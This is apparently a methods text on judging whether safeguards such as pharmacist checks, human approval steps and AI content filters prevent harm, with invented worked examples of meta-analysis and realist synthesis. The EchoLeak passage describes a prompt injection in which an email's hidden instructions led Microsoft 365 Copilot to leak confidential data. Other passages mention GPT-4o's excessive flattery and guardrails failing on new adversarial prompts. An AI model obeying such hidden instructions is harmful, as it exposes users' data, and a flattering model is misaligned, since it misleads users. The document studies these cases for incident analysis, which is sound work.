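Agreement between raters doesn't show that they are right. Naranjo and colleagues had no definite standard to check their raters against, and they acknowledge that raters who agree "could also all be wrong". According to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, causality assessment cannot prove the connection between drug and event or measure precisely how likely it is. So a score of 7 can help rank reports, but it shouldn't be treated as a probability.

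### Switching a safeguard off and on

Withdrawal and re-exposure also work for safeguards, but with the expected results reversed. A side effect should fade when the patient stops the drug, whereas harm that a safeguard has been preventing should return when someone switches the safeguard off and fall again when they switch it back on. Naranjo and colleagues reverse their questions in this way for reactions that appear when a patient stops a drug.

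Suppose the chatbot provider switched its filter off for two weeks in June. If dangerous replies rose to April's level and then dropped once the filter was on again, the forum's closure could hardly be the reason, since the forum stayed closed throughout. Any other cause would have to come and go on the same dates, so this test is much more convincing than a single comparison of April with May.

Switching off the safeguard would also mean knowingly giving people instructions for explosives. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre says that re-exposing a patient to a suspected drug is "rarely ethically justified", and the case against switching off a safeguard can be even stronger, because the possible victims of an explosion, unlike the patient, can't consent. The same objection applies to switching off the hospital pharmacist's check on medication orders. But a software team could reasonably switch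 off an automatic code checker in alternate weeks if a second check catches faults before the code reaches customers. The team would count the faults that reach the second check.

If it would be wrong to turn off a safeguard on purpose, an investigator can look for a time when it failed by accident, such as a six-hour filter outage. Engineers can also replay the logged prompts in a closed copy of the system with the filter off. This test is safe because no user sees the replies. It shows what the chatbot would have written, but not whether the user would have acted on it.

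In some cases, switching a safeguard off would reveal little even if it were ethical:

- The harm may be too rare. If a serious leak happens once every two years without the safeguard, about 99 weeks in 100 will pass without one, so a quiet week with the safeguard off means almost nothing.
- The effect may outlast the safeguard. Doctors whom a pharmacist has corrected for a year may go on writing better orders after the check ends, and attackers who gave up may not notice that the filter has gone.
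- People may compensate. Nurses who know that no pharmacist is checking may read each order twice.
- Another safeguard may catch the same errors. Each of two good filters can look useless when engineers switch off only one of them.

Naranjo's scale doesn't solve the last problem. For a patient on several drugs, assessors score each drug separately and treat the one with the highest score as the most likely cause. Manjhi and colleagues point out that this method doesn't consider interactions between drugs. Testing two safeguards that back each other up would require switching both off, which is usually the most dangerous option.

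### Incidents with AI agents

Clues to the cause are harder to find when the system is an AI agent, which takes many steps by itself and uses tools such as a browser or an email account. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework for tracing the causes of incidents involving agents, based on methods that accident investigators use in fields like aviation. The framework divides causes into three groups and links each group to the records that could reveal it.

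| Cause | What it covers | Records an investigator needs most |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and methods, the developer's standing instructions, and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to users and tools) | Standing instructions, logs from filters and other scaffolding, system documentation, a log of changes |
| Contextual factors | An unclear task, faulty or overly powerful tools, false or malicious information | The user's prompts, outside material the agent read, the tools' versions, permissions and errors |
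| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry it out | The model's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

System and contextual factors lead to a cognitive error, which leads to the incident. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to describe observable behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks as people do. Written reasoning, records of actions and timestamps help with all three groups.

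They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. Researchers found that an attacker could make Copilot reveal confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, even if the user clicked on nothing. Microsoft fixed the weakness after the researchers reported it. Public accounts show part of the causal chain. The attacker's email was a contextual factor, and the scaffolding, which caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output, was a system factor.

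The cognitive error is still uncertain. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's own, or it may have recognized them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The two explanations suggest different remedies, and Copilot's written reasoning might show which is correct. A passage identifying the instructions as an attack would be nearly conclusive evidence that Copilot recognized them. Finding no such passage would be weaker evidence that it mistook them for the user's because, as Ezell and colleagues caution, a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its actions.

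Logs of each component are especially useful for finding out why a safeguard failed. Suppose a malicious email that a filter should have stopped causes a leak. The filter may never have received the email, may have classified it as harmless, or may have raised a warning that the rest of the system didn't act on. The leak looks the same in all three cases, and only a record of the filter's inputs and outputs can distinguish them. Retraining the filter would fix the problem only if it had misclassified the email.

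Even a developer with access to every record sometimes can't identify a single cause. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have caused the problem together.

Outsiders usually have far less information. Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases lack activity logs, system details and information about tools. Developers also delete data, often for good privacy reasons. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. An investigator who hears of an incident six weeks later may therefore have no data for testing an explanation.

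### When a safeguard works, nothing happens

Investigators of EchoLeak had an email, a leak and a patch to examine. When a safeguard succeeds, investigators instead have to explain why a harm didn't occur. To credit the safeguard, they must show that the danger was real, that the safeguard acted on it, and that nothing else would have stopped the harm.

Most of this evidence comes from blocked attempts and near misses. A blocked reply shows that the filter acted, but it shows that the danger was real only if the reply contained, say, working instructions for explosives rather than a chemistry lesson. Ezell and colleagues' framework covers both incidents and hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to an incident. An investigator can therefore trace the causes of a near miss in the same way as those of an accident.

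The last condition is the hardest to meet. In the invented hospital, pharmacists stop 40 wrong doses and miss 10, but nurses might have caught some of those 40 before they reached patients. Suppose the records show that nurses stopped 3 of the 10 that the pharmacists missed. If nurses would have caught the same 30% of the other 40, they would have stopped 12, so the pharmacists' check kept 28 from reaching patients. Even 28 may be too high, since the errors that pharmacists catch are probably easier to spot.

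Some safeguards deter people from trying at all. If the provider had announced its filter, people might have stopped asking for explosives, and an empty log would then be a sign of success. The hoop test in the earlier example works only because nobody outside the company knew about the filter, so the filter could reduce harm only by blocking replies. To test for deterrence, an investigator would need other evidence, such as a drop in attempts right after the announcement, or messages in which attackers advise each other to use a different chatbot.

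In "Silver Blaze", the dog at the stable did nothing on the night the horse disappeared, which suggests that the visitor was someone it knew. This inference assumes that the dog would have barked at a stranger, and Collier counts the clue as only a "straw in the wind", meaning weak evidence. Interpreting a filter's empty log requires a similar assumption, that the filter would have stopped dangerous replies, but the provider can check this by sending it known dangerous replies every day. If the filter stops 98 out of 100 of them, an empty log probably means that it received few such replies. Without this check, the log may be empty because the filter is broken.

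### What one case leaves open

A single well-documented case can refute a sweeping claim. If a software team says that its coding agent cannot reach the customer database, one log of the agent deleting a customer's record proves the team wrong. One case can also show that a mechanism is possible. If a pharmacist notices a tenfold overdose and cancels the order, that case shows that a pharmacist's review can stop a dosing error.

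A single report doesn't show how often the mechanism operates. The cancelled order could have happened whether pharmacists catch nine overdoses in ten or one in a hundred. Similarly, the 0.89 in the filter example is the probability that the filter caused most of one fall, at one provider, in one month. It doesn't measure the share of dangerous replies that the filter stops or the chance that it would work for a bank.

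*Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from the environment and development research institute IIED, says the method can show how and why a cause produced an effect but can't estimate an intervention's net effect. Even a perfect account of how the filter stopped a bomb-maker would leave out the people in crisis whose messages it also blocked.

Identifying a drug-safety signal typically takes more than one report, according to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment*. The Centre's assessors judge a series of reports by the criteria that Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965, which include whether different observers in different places find the same association. But a series only helps show how often a safeguard works if it includes the failures. A pharmacy log, for example, would have to record both the wrong doses that pharmacists stopped and those they missed.

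## When can results from different deployments be averaged?

Researchers can use meta-analysis to average the results of several deployments if every result estimates the same effect and comes with a standard error, a measure of how far chance is likely to have moved the result. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) explains the method in a handbook from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Its first heading is "Do not start here!", because an average can badly mislead people who haven't decided what they are averaging.

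### Choosing the effect to estimate

An estimand is the exact effect that researchers set out to estimate. It specifies whose cases count, which outcome matters and what the safeguard is compared with. Two reports on "human review of AI output" can have different estimands even if they come from the same hospital.

The alternative matters most. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, which used written cases of kidney disease, clinicians included the right diagnosis in their top three for 57.5% of cases with a language model's help and 37.2% without it. The model alone, GPT-5, managed 77.1%. So giving clinicians the model raised accuracy by 20 points, while putting a clinician between the model and the answer lowered it by 20. A hospital that wants to know whether to require a doctor's approval needs the second comparison, because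 without the approval step the AI system would act alone. (The trial isn't a test of an approval step, since diagnosing a written case differs from checking someone else's prescription.)

The same reversal appears in a much larger collection. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, not all of them medical. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. An average that mixed these two comparisons would not measure either difference.

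Layered safeguards need even more care. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, define three estimands that researchers easily confuse:

- *Behaviour-level co-vulnerability* is the extent to which the same kinds of harmful request get past each safeguard when an attacker can tailor the wording to each one.
- *Prompt-level co-failure* is the extent to which two safeguards miss the same input.
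- *Assembled-stack residual* is how often an attacker gets past all the safeguards together, as the provider has deployed them.

A deployer faces the third, and neither of the others predicts it. For the second, Alotaibi and Ahmed give an exact formula. If two safeguards miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same inputs, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

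Suppose two filters each miss 10% of dangerous prompts. Together they miss 1% if their failures are unrelated, but 5.5% if the correlation between their failures is 0.5. If we test each filter separately, on different prompts, we learn their individual miss rates but not this correlation. We therefore can't learn how well the pair works by averaging more of these tests.

### From counts to an average

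Suppose five organisations each add a human approval step to an AI system: a hospital for prescribing, a bank for payments, a shop for customer refunds, a software team for code release and a benefits office for its decisions. Everything about these five is invented. The estimand is the risk that an AI error takes effect when a person must approve the decision, divided by the risk when the decision takes effect without approval. Assume for now that each organisation has made a fair comparison.

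The hospital's report might say that 30 wrong doses reached patients in 10,000 orders with approval, against 150 in 10,000 orders without it. The risk ratio is 30 ÷ 150 = 0.2, which means that approval prevented 80% of the wrong doses. Analysts work with the natural logarithm of the ratio, here −1.6, because it treats halving and doubling a risk as changes of equal size. The four counts also give the standard error:

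standard error = √(1/30 − 1/10,000 + 1/150 − 1/10,000) = 0.2

To keep the arithmetic simple, all five sites have this standard error.

| Site (invented) | Log risk ratio | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital prescribing | −1.6 | 0.20 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Bank payments | −1.2 | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.45 |
| Customer refunds | −0.1 | 0.90 | 0.61 to 1.34 |
| Code release | −0.9 | 0.41 | 0.27 to 0.60 |
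| Benefits office | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.83 to 1.81 |

We use the ratio of the two risks rather than their difference because the difference depends on how common wrong doses would be without the check. A check that stops 80% of wrong doses works equally well on every ward, but it prevents 120 per 10,000 orders on a ward that would otherwise have 150, and only 12 on a ward that would otherwise have 15. Deeks and colleagues report that ratios are, on average, more consistent between studies, and advise against averaging differences without a clear reason.

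Risk ratios work poorly when harm is rare. If a provider had no serious incidents before or after it installed a filter, its risk ratio is 0 ÷ 0, and its report adds nothing to the average, no matter how many similar reports there are. This will affect many safeguards against the worst harms.

Each site's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error. If yᵢ is the log risk ratio at site i and sᵢ its standard error, then

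wᵢ = 1 ÷ sᵢ²  average = Σwᵢyᵢ ÷ Σwᵢ

Every site has the same weight, 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25, so the weighted average is the ordinary mean, −0.72, which is a risk ratio of 0.49. If approval had the same effect everywhere, the standard error of the average would be 1 ÷ √125 = 0.09, and the 95% interval for the risk ratio would run from 0.41 to 0.58. The estimates for the hospital, the bank, the shop and the benefits office all fall well outside that interval, although the result looks like a precise finding that approval halves the risk.

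### Measuring how much the effect varies

Real variation in the effect between deployments, beyond what chance would produce, is heterogeneity. The usual test for it adds up the squared distances of the k results from their average, with the same weights:

Q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − average)²

If only chance separated the sites, Q would be about k − 1, which is 4 here. It is 56.7. Two further quantities follow from it:

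I² = (Q − (k − 1)) ÷ Q = 52.7 ÷ 56.7 = 93%

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) ÷ (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ² ÷ Σwᵢ) = 52.7 ÷ 100 = 0.53

I² is the percentage of the variability in the results that comes from heterogeneity and not from chance. τ² is the variance of the true effects themselves, on the log scale. (This is the simplest way to estimate τ², though others often perform better. When all standard errors are equal, as here, the method that Deeks and colleagues describe as the default in Cochrane's software gives the same answer.)

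I² is the share of the scatter in results that reflects real differences between sites rather than chance. People often mistake it for the amount by which a safeguard's effect varies. If the five sites had been smaller, with standard errors of 0.6 instead of 0.2, the same τ² would give an I² of only 59%. The approval step's effect would vary just as much between sites, but chance would account for more of the scatter.

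To allow for heterogeneity, analysts use a random-effects model, in which every site has its own true effect:

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here μ is the average of the true effects, uᵢ is how far site i's true effect lies from that average (with variance τ²), and eᵢ is chance error (with variance sᵢ²). The weights become 1 ÷ (sᵢ² + τ²), or about 1.76 per site. The pooled risk ratio is still 0.49, but its standard error grows from 0.09 to 0.34 and its 95% interval widens to 0.25–0.94.

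When standard errors differ, the model also makes the weights more equal. In a worked example from Cochrane with five trials of inpatient rehabilitation, the largest trial's weight falls from 39% to 34% and the smallest's rises from 9% to 11%.

Analysts often average results without justifying why they ignored the differences between them. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* covers 31 Cochrane reviews that didn't use a random-effects model. In 26 of them, the results varied enough to suggest moderate or large heterogeneity, and none of the 26 gave a reason for ignoring it.

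### What the average says about the next site

The interval from 0.25 to 0.94 describes uncertainty about the *average* effect. A sixth organisation wants to know what approval would do there, and for that it needs a prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new, comparable deployment should fall:

M ± t × √(τ² + SE(M)²)

M is the pooled log risk ratio, SE(M) its standard error, and t a multiplier that depends on the number of sites. With five sites, t has 4 degrees of freedom and equals 2.78:

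−0.72 ± 2.78 × √(0.53 + 0.11) = −2.94 to 1.50

As a risk ratio, the range for the next site is about 0.05 to 4.5, so the approval step could do anything there from preventing 95% of the errors to more than quadrupling them. Under the model's assumptions, the chance that it would increase errors at all is roughly one in five. The average effect can therefore be clearly favourable even when the next site has a real chance of ending up worse off.

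Whether the result is "clearly favourable" depends on the choice of method. The interval from 0.25 to 0.94 is calculated as if τ² were known, but five sites give only a rough estimate of it. For more than two studies with some heterogeneity, Cochrane now recommends the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method, which allows for this uncertainty. With that method, the interval for the five sites runs from 0.19 to 1.24, which includes the possibility of no effect.

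The prediction interval is also unreliable because it assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve, and five sites are too few to check that. Deeks and colleagues encourage its use only with a reasonable number of studies, such as five or more. They also say that quoting an average may mislead when results differ in direction. We couldn't tell from I² alone whether they do. Five sites with risk ratios all between 0.1 and 0.5 could have an equally high I², but we would at least expect approval to help there.

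The average treats a wrong refund and a wrong dose as the same sort of event, and it weights sites by precision, not by how many people they serve. A risk ratio of 0.49 therefore doesn't mean that approval would halve the total number of errors across the five organisations, let alone the total harm. Deeks and colleagues accept that combining apples and oranges makes sense if the question is about fruit. Averaging these results similarly makes sense for the general question of whether approval steps tend to reduce errors, but a benefits office deciding whether to introduce one needs to know whether it would reduce errors in its own work.

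### Clinicians working with language models

Real evidence on people working with AI is more limited than in the invented example. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched four databases up to June 2025 for studies that compared clinicians using a language model with clinicians working alone. They found ten peer-reviewed studies that qualified, but could pool only two or three for any one outcome.

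| Outcome | Studies pooled | Effect of adding the model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of diagnosis or interpretation | 2 | Risk ratio 1.59 (above 1 is better) | 0.08 to 32.74 |
| Combined score for diagnosis and management | 2 | +4.88 percentage points | +0.65 to +9.12 |
| Time taken | 3 | +0.4 minutes | −4.18 to +4.97 |

The intervals for accuracy and time are consistent with no effect. The interval for the combined score excludes no effect, but its prediction interval runs from −31.65 to +41.42 points, so the result is almost no help in predicting the effect at the next hospital. The prediction interval is that wide mostly because there are only two studies. With two studies, t has one degree of freedom and equals 12.71, which makes the interval very wide almost regardless of what the studies found.

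Wang and colleagues also found that the quality of clinical documents improved with a model's help, but factual error rates remained at roughly 26% to 36%. Someone who pooled only the quality scores would miss these error rates.

These results compare clinicians using a model with clinicians working alone, so they don't measure a safeguard's effect. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always do better than the model.

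More trials would make the average more precise only if they estimated the same effect. The kidney trial found a gain of 20 points from a language model, while an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues found a gain of 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8. Doctors in Goh's comparison group could use conventional reference sources, but those in the kidney trial's comparison group had no competing resources. The kidney researchers give this as one likely reason for their larger gain. The average of the two gains, 11 points, wouldn't describe doctors in either situation.

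### Why test scores for filters pool badly

A filter's score can depend heavily on the choice of prompts, so scores may be unsuitable for pooling even when developers test thousands of prompts and the standard errors are small. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models, which are filters that sort prompts into harmful and harmless, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The best filter overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, sorted 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

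If we pooled Qwen3Guard's two scores with the weights described above, the public prompts would get 96% of the weight because there are so many more of them, and the average would be 89%. That number would mislead anyone who expects new kinds of misuse. A standard error measures how precisely a test estimates performance on prompts like those in the test, and it doesn't reflect whether real users write such prompts.

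The two scores also measure different things. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless prompts that a filter should let through, compared with 10 of the new prompts. A filter that blocked nothing would therefore score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. A reader can use Young's totals to calculate scores for the harmful prompts alone, with a small uncertainty about how each filter handled the ten harmless new prompts.

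| Filter | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard did get worse on the new prompts. LlamaGuard's apparent fall of 26 points comes entirely from the change in the mix of prompts, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful ones in both sets. Young's conclusion that every model became substantially worse on new prompts is therefore too strong for LlamaGuard.

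Young suggests that some filters' training data may have included the public prompts, but acknowledges that the test can't prove this. The sample of new prompts is small, with a margin of error of 8.2 points. The prompts also reflect ideas about what would get past a filter, so ordinary misuse might be easier to catch. Like other test results, these scores don't measure how much harm a filter prevents in real use.

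### Explaining the variation with few sites

When I² is 93%, most analysts will want to know what the successful sites have in common. They can use meta-regression, which fits a line to predict each site's effect from a characteristic such as the number of cases per reviewer. Deeks and colleagues advise against this with fewer than ten studies, and analysts are typically advised to have at least ten studies for each characteristic.

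With only a few sites, an irrelevant characteristic can match the pattern of results by chance. Five sites can be divided into two groups in only 15 ways. Suppose an analyst checks 20 characteristics that have nothing to do with the approval step, such as whether the organisation's name has more than ten letters, and each is equally likely to produce any of the 15 divisions. The chance that at least one of them exactly separates the three sites with large benefits from the other two is 75%. The analyst could then come up with a plausible explanation for the match.

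More sites would reduce this problem but leave two others. Sites with experienced reviewers may also have better software, and a meta-regression can't separate their effects unless some sites have only one of the two. Site averages can also hide effects within sites. If reviewers everywhere miss more errors on busy days, but all the sites are equally busy on average, comparing sites will show no effect of workload. Deeks and colleagues consider differences within studies more reliable than differences between them, so a hospital that reports its quiet and busy days separately may be more useful than several extra hospitals.

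### Missing results and shared models

A meta-analysis can include only results that someone has made available. Suppose 200 organisations try a safeguard that does nothing. Each measures its log risk ratio with a standard error of 0.2 and publishes only if it finds a statistically significant reduction in harm. About five will find one by luck. On average, their pooled risk ratio will be around 0.63, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.75. Since all five had to pass the same threshold, their results will be close together and I² will usually be 0%, which will make the useless safeguard look dependable as well as effective.

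Publication bias is a serious risk for AI safeguards because much of the evidence comes from people presenting their own tools. One warning sign is that small studies report larger benefits than big ones, since a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. With five reports, though, nobody could tell that pattern from chance. A random-effects model makes the bias worse by giving small studies more weight.

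The formulas also assume that the results are independent. Hospitals that buy the same AI system share its mistakes, and a single update can make those mistakes easier or harder for pharmacists to spot at every hospital at once. If k equally precise results have a correlation of ρ with each other, they carry as much information as this number of independent results:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, twenty hospitals provide as much information as 1.9 independent ones, and adding more hospitals could never raise that figure above two. I² does not reveal this problem either, because a shared flaw makes the results agree. Analysts may therefore mistake one repeated finding for twenty independent ones. They can reduce the problem by first averaging results from hospitals that use the same model and then comparing models, but only if the reports name the model.

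Deployments that share a model can still produce different results. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which performance differed markedly between hospitals, and concludes that good results may not carry over even for widely deployed systems. The paper covers 25 reviews of clinical AI. It treats a theme's recurrence across them as a sign of prominence rather than independent confirmation, because the reviews may draw on the same sources.

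### When researchers can't pool the effects

Many deployment reports will lack a standard error, or measure outcomes too different to average. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, call it "unacceptable" to count how many reports found a statistically significant benefit instead. Suppose ten hospitals each find that a safeguard reduces errors by 30%, with a standard error of 0.25 on the log scale. None of the ten results is significant on its own, but pooling them gives a significant risk ratio of 0.70, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 0.82.

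*Synthesis without meta-analysis (SWiM) in systematic reviews*, a reporting guideline for such reviews, lists better options. One is to summarise the effects without averaging them, which for the five invented sites gives a median risk ratio of 0.41 and a range from 0.20 to 1.22. Another is to count how many effects go in each direction, whether or not they are significant. Four of the five sites saw fewer errors, but four or more would do so 19% of the time even if approval made no difference. A third is to combine the P values from each site's significance test, which can show that a safeguard had some effect at one or more sites, but not at which sites or how large it was.

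Another option is to rank safeguards within each study. Woods and Seymour (2023), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, did this to investigate which security controls best protect organisations from hackers. They found 18 studies, 11 of them from industry, with 128 variables between them. They couldn't compare effect sizes directly because the studies used different statistical designs and measured different outcomes, from infected devices to insurance claims. Instead, they grouped similar controls and looked for those that came near the top within each study. The two that consistently did were reducing the number of ways into a network, for example by closing unused connections, and installing security updates quickly.

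Ranking controls works even when studies differ, because each control is compared only with others in the same study, under the same conditions. But a ranking doesn't show how much harm a control prevents, and a mediocre control will rank first in a study that tested only poor ones.

A study of Microsoft accounts found that multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, reduced the risk of a break-in by 99%. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared eleven controls across organisations, multi-factor authentication had the weakest association with fewer insurance claims. The Microsoft result is for individual accounts, while Marsh's is for whole organisations, which an attacker can enter through any account or machine that lacks the protection. Woods and Seymour suggest that organisations may have introduced multi-factor authentication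 unevenly, or that Marsh's clients may face more capable attackers. Marsh also didn't adjust for other differences between organisations.

That last point matters because, in another of the studies, organisations with multi-factor authentication paid 69% of ransom demands, while those without it paid 81%. Multi-factor authentication doesn't obviously help anyone recover from an attack. The difference more likely arises because organisations that use it are better run in other ways.

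Woods and Seymour discuss two further biases that are likely to affect studies of AI safeguards. Microsoft and Google evaluated their own products, and a company is unlikely to publish a study showing that its product fails. Researchers also study what they can easily measure, which in security means what they can see from outside an organisation's network. Controls inside the network may work just as well but be missing from the rankings. Commercial interest probably doesn't explain the ranking of the top two controls, though, because they are mostly routine work that nobody can sell as a product.

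### Automating the work

A systematic review often takes people more than a thousand hours, but AI can now do most of the work of a meta-analysis. *AUTOSYNTHESIS* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) presents a group of AI agents that takes a question in plain language, searches for studies, decides which qualify, extracts the numbers and fits a random-effects model. The paper tests the system on whether messages written by language models persuade people better than other messages, a question human researchers had already answered with a meta-analysis of seven studies.

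AutoSynthesis found five of the seven and added three, one of which wasn't relevant. Its pooled effect was 0.143 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.059 to 0.226, compared with the human researchers' 0.020. The gap is smaller than 0.20, a tolerance taken from earlier work on reanalysis that is larger than either estimate, so Taherinezhad and colleagues count this as close agreement. A reader of the automated version would conclude that language models are somewhat more persuasive, while the human estimate is close to zero.

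That gap came mainly from differences in which studies the system found and accepted. Better agents will probably close it, but they can't supply missing data. AutoSynthesis judged 19 papers eligible but used only eight, because it couldn't obtain the statistics it needed for the rest. One of its agents deletes any extracted number that it can't find in the paper, which is a sensible defence against invented figures. Human reviewers sometimes recover a missing number by writing to the researchers, but that works only if somebody kept it. If the hospital never counted wrong doses before its pharmacists began checking orders, nobody can extract a risk ratio from its report.

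## Why does the same safeguard work in one place and fail in another?

A report that can't supply a risk ratio may still describe how a hospital's pharmacists worked, such as whether they opened the patient's record before signing and what happened when they objected to an order. Researchers use realist synthesis, also called realist review, to combine such descriptions and explain why an effect varies between deployments. A meta-analysis of a few sites can measure this variation but seldom explain it.

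The method grew out of work by Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley. TASO's *Realist evaluation* quotes their 1997 argument that "causal outcomes follow from mechanisms acting in contexts". *Realist review* (Pawson, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2005) explains how to apply this idea to a body of reports. It contrasts the idea with the reasoning behind clinical trials, in which researchers infer a cause if they introduce something and a result follows. A realist also wants to know how one leads to the other, and under what conditions. The answer is a context-mechanism-outcome configuration, a statement of which mechanism a safeguard triggers in a particular context, and what outcome results.

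### How a realist synthesis proceeds

Researchers first write down why people expect the safeguard to work. This explanation is called the programme theory, and there are usually several competing ones. Pawson and colleagues' main example is publishing hospital ratings. This might improve poor hospitals because patients go elsewhere, regulators step in, or bad publicity shames the staff. It might also fail because hospitals dispute the data, or because staff focus on what the ratings measure and neglect the rest.

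The researchers then look for evidence that bears on each theory. If patient choice drives improvement, admissions should shift after the ratings come out. Evidence can come from other fields too, so studies of school league tables may help explain hospital ratings. Such studies are hard to find with keywords. In one review by a member of Pawson's team, 52% of the empirical studies came from following up references and 35% from searching databases.

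Wong, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2013), in *RAMESES publication standards*, list 19 items that a panel of 37 experts agreed a realist synthesis should report. Under these standards, researchers should judge each piece of data by its relevance to the theory and the credibility of the method behind it, rather than accept or reject a whole document. An incident report with no exposure figures can't be used to calculate a rate, but it may contain the only good account of how an error got past a reviewer.

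Next, the researchers code the contexts, mechanisms and outcomes described in the reports, look for recurring patterns, and try to explain them. Wong and colleagues cite a review of proposals to ban smoking in cars that carry children, which found that many smokers supported a ban. When the reviewers searched further, they found evidence that smokers wanted to protect children from harm. The reviewers proposed this as the mechanism and looked for more studies to test it.

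Finally, the researchers compare their original theory with the configuration that best explains the pattern, and revise the theory. Their conclusions look like "in circumstances such as A, try B". Pawson and colleagues say the method will never produce a generalizable effect size.

### Mechanisms, moderators and safeguards

A safeguard is easy to confuse with its mechanism. *What's in a mechanism?* (Dalkin, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of security cameras, which reduce crime only if they persuade potential offenders that they are more likely to be caught. The cameras are the safeguard, and the change in what offenders expect is the mechanism.

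Dalkin and colleagues divide a mechanism into the resources that a programme offers and the reasoning with which people respond:

resources + context → reasoning → outcome

For the pharmacist's check, the resources are the patient's record on the screen and a button that holds the order. The context includes how much time the pharmacist has. The reasoning might be "this dose looks high for a child, so I'll hold it" or "these are always fine".

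Meta-regression looks for moderators, which are characteristics that go with a larger or smaller effect, such as the number of orders per pharmacist. Finding a moderator narrows down the possible explanations but doesn't show which is right, because a busy pharmacist might sign without opening the record or might open it and misread it. A hospital could address the first problem by displaying the dose limit next to the signature box, but shorter shifts might help more with the second.

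### Working through an approval step

Suppose three hospitals each require a pharmacist to sign the medication orders that an AI system drafts. The initial programme theory is that a pharmacist who must sign every order will notice wrong doses and stop them. Each hospital logged how often its pharmacists opened the patient's record, and a later review at each hospital found 50 wrong doses among the AI system's drafts.

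| Invented hospital | Orders per pharmacist per hour | Records opened before signing | Wrong doses noticed | Wrong doses stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 95% | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| City | 200 | 5% | 4 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Coast | 10 | 95% | 40 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

North fits the theory. At City, a pharmacist has 18 seconds per order and rarely opens the record, so the theory needs a condition about time. Coast's pharmacists have as much time as North's and notice just as many errors, but most of those errors still reach patients. According to Coast's report, only a doctor can cancel an order there. Pharmacists leave a comment and sign, and doctors often read the comment too late.

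An analyst who had only the workload and the number of wrong doses stopped would see that City did badly and would have no explanation for Coast. The two middle columns show where the process broke down. The revised theory has three configurations:

| Context | How pharmacists respond to the duty to sign | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time, and power to hold an order | They compare the dose with the record and hold the order if it is wrong | They stop most wrong doses |
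| 18 seconds per order | They treat the signature as routine | Most wrong doses pass unnoticed |
| Enough time, but no power to hold an order | They notice the error, comment and sign | The hospital has a record of the error, but the dose usually reaches the patient |

Research makes these conditions plausible. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites work arguing that a clinician's presence isn't enough for meaningful oversight, which also requires the knowledge and mental space to judge the AI system's output, the authority to decide, and a real opportunity to intervene. It also cites evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as the alerts repeat.

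The revised theory still needs to be tested, because the researchers built it from the same three reports it explains, and the three hospitals differ in many ways. Suppose a fourth hospital's workload doubles mid-year. If the theory is right, the pharmacists there should open fewer records and notice a smaller share of wrong doses as a result. If they open as many records as before but notice fewer errors, the explanation for City is probably wrong.

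The researchers should also test the rival theory that the check works mainly because doctors correct the AI system's drafts more carefully when they know a colleague will read them. If this theory is right, fewer wrong doses should reach the pharmacist.

### Audits and training in public agencies

The most relevant real example is *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector* (Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues, 2025), a review of empirical studies on how public bodies put principles such as fairness and accountability into practice when they use AI. The researchers searched a database in March 2024, found 1,301 records, read 89 in full and kept 21. Nine of these studies are from Scandinavia, and most of the 21 concern systems that support officials' decisions in areas like welfare and immigration.

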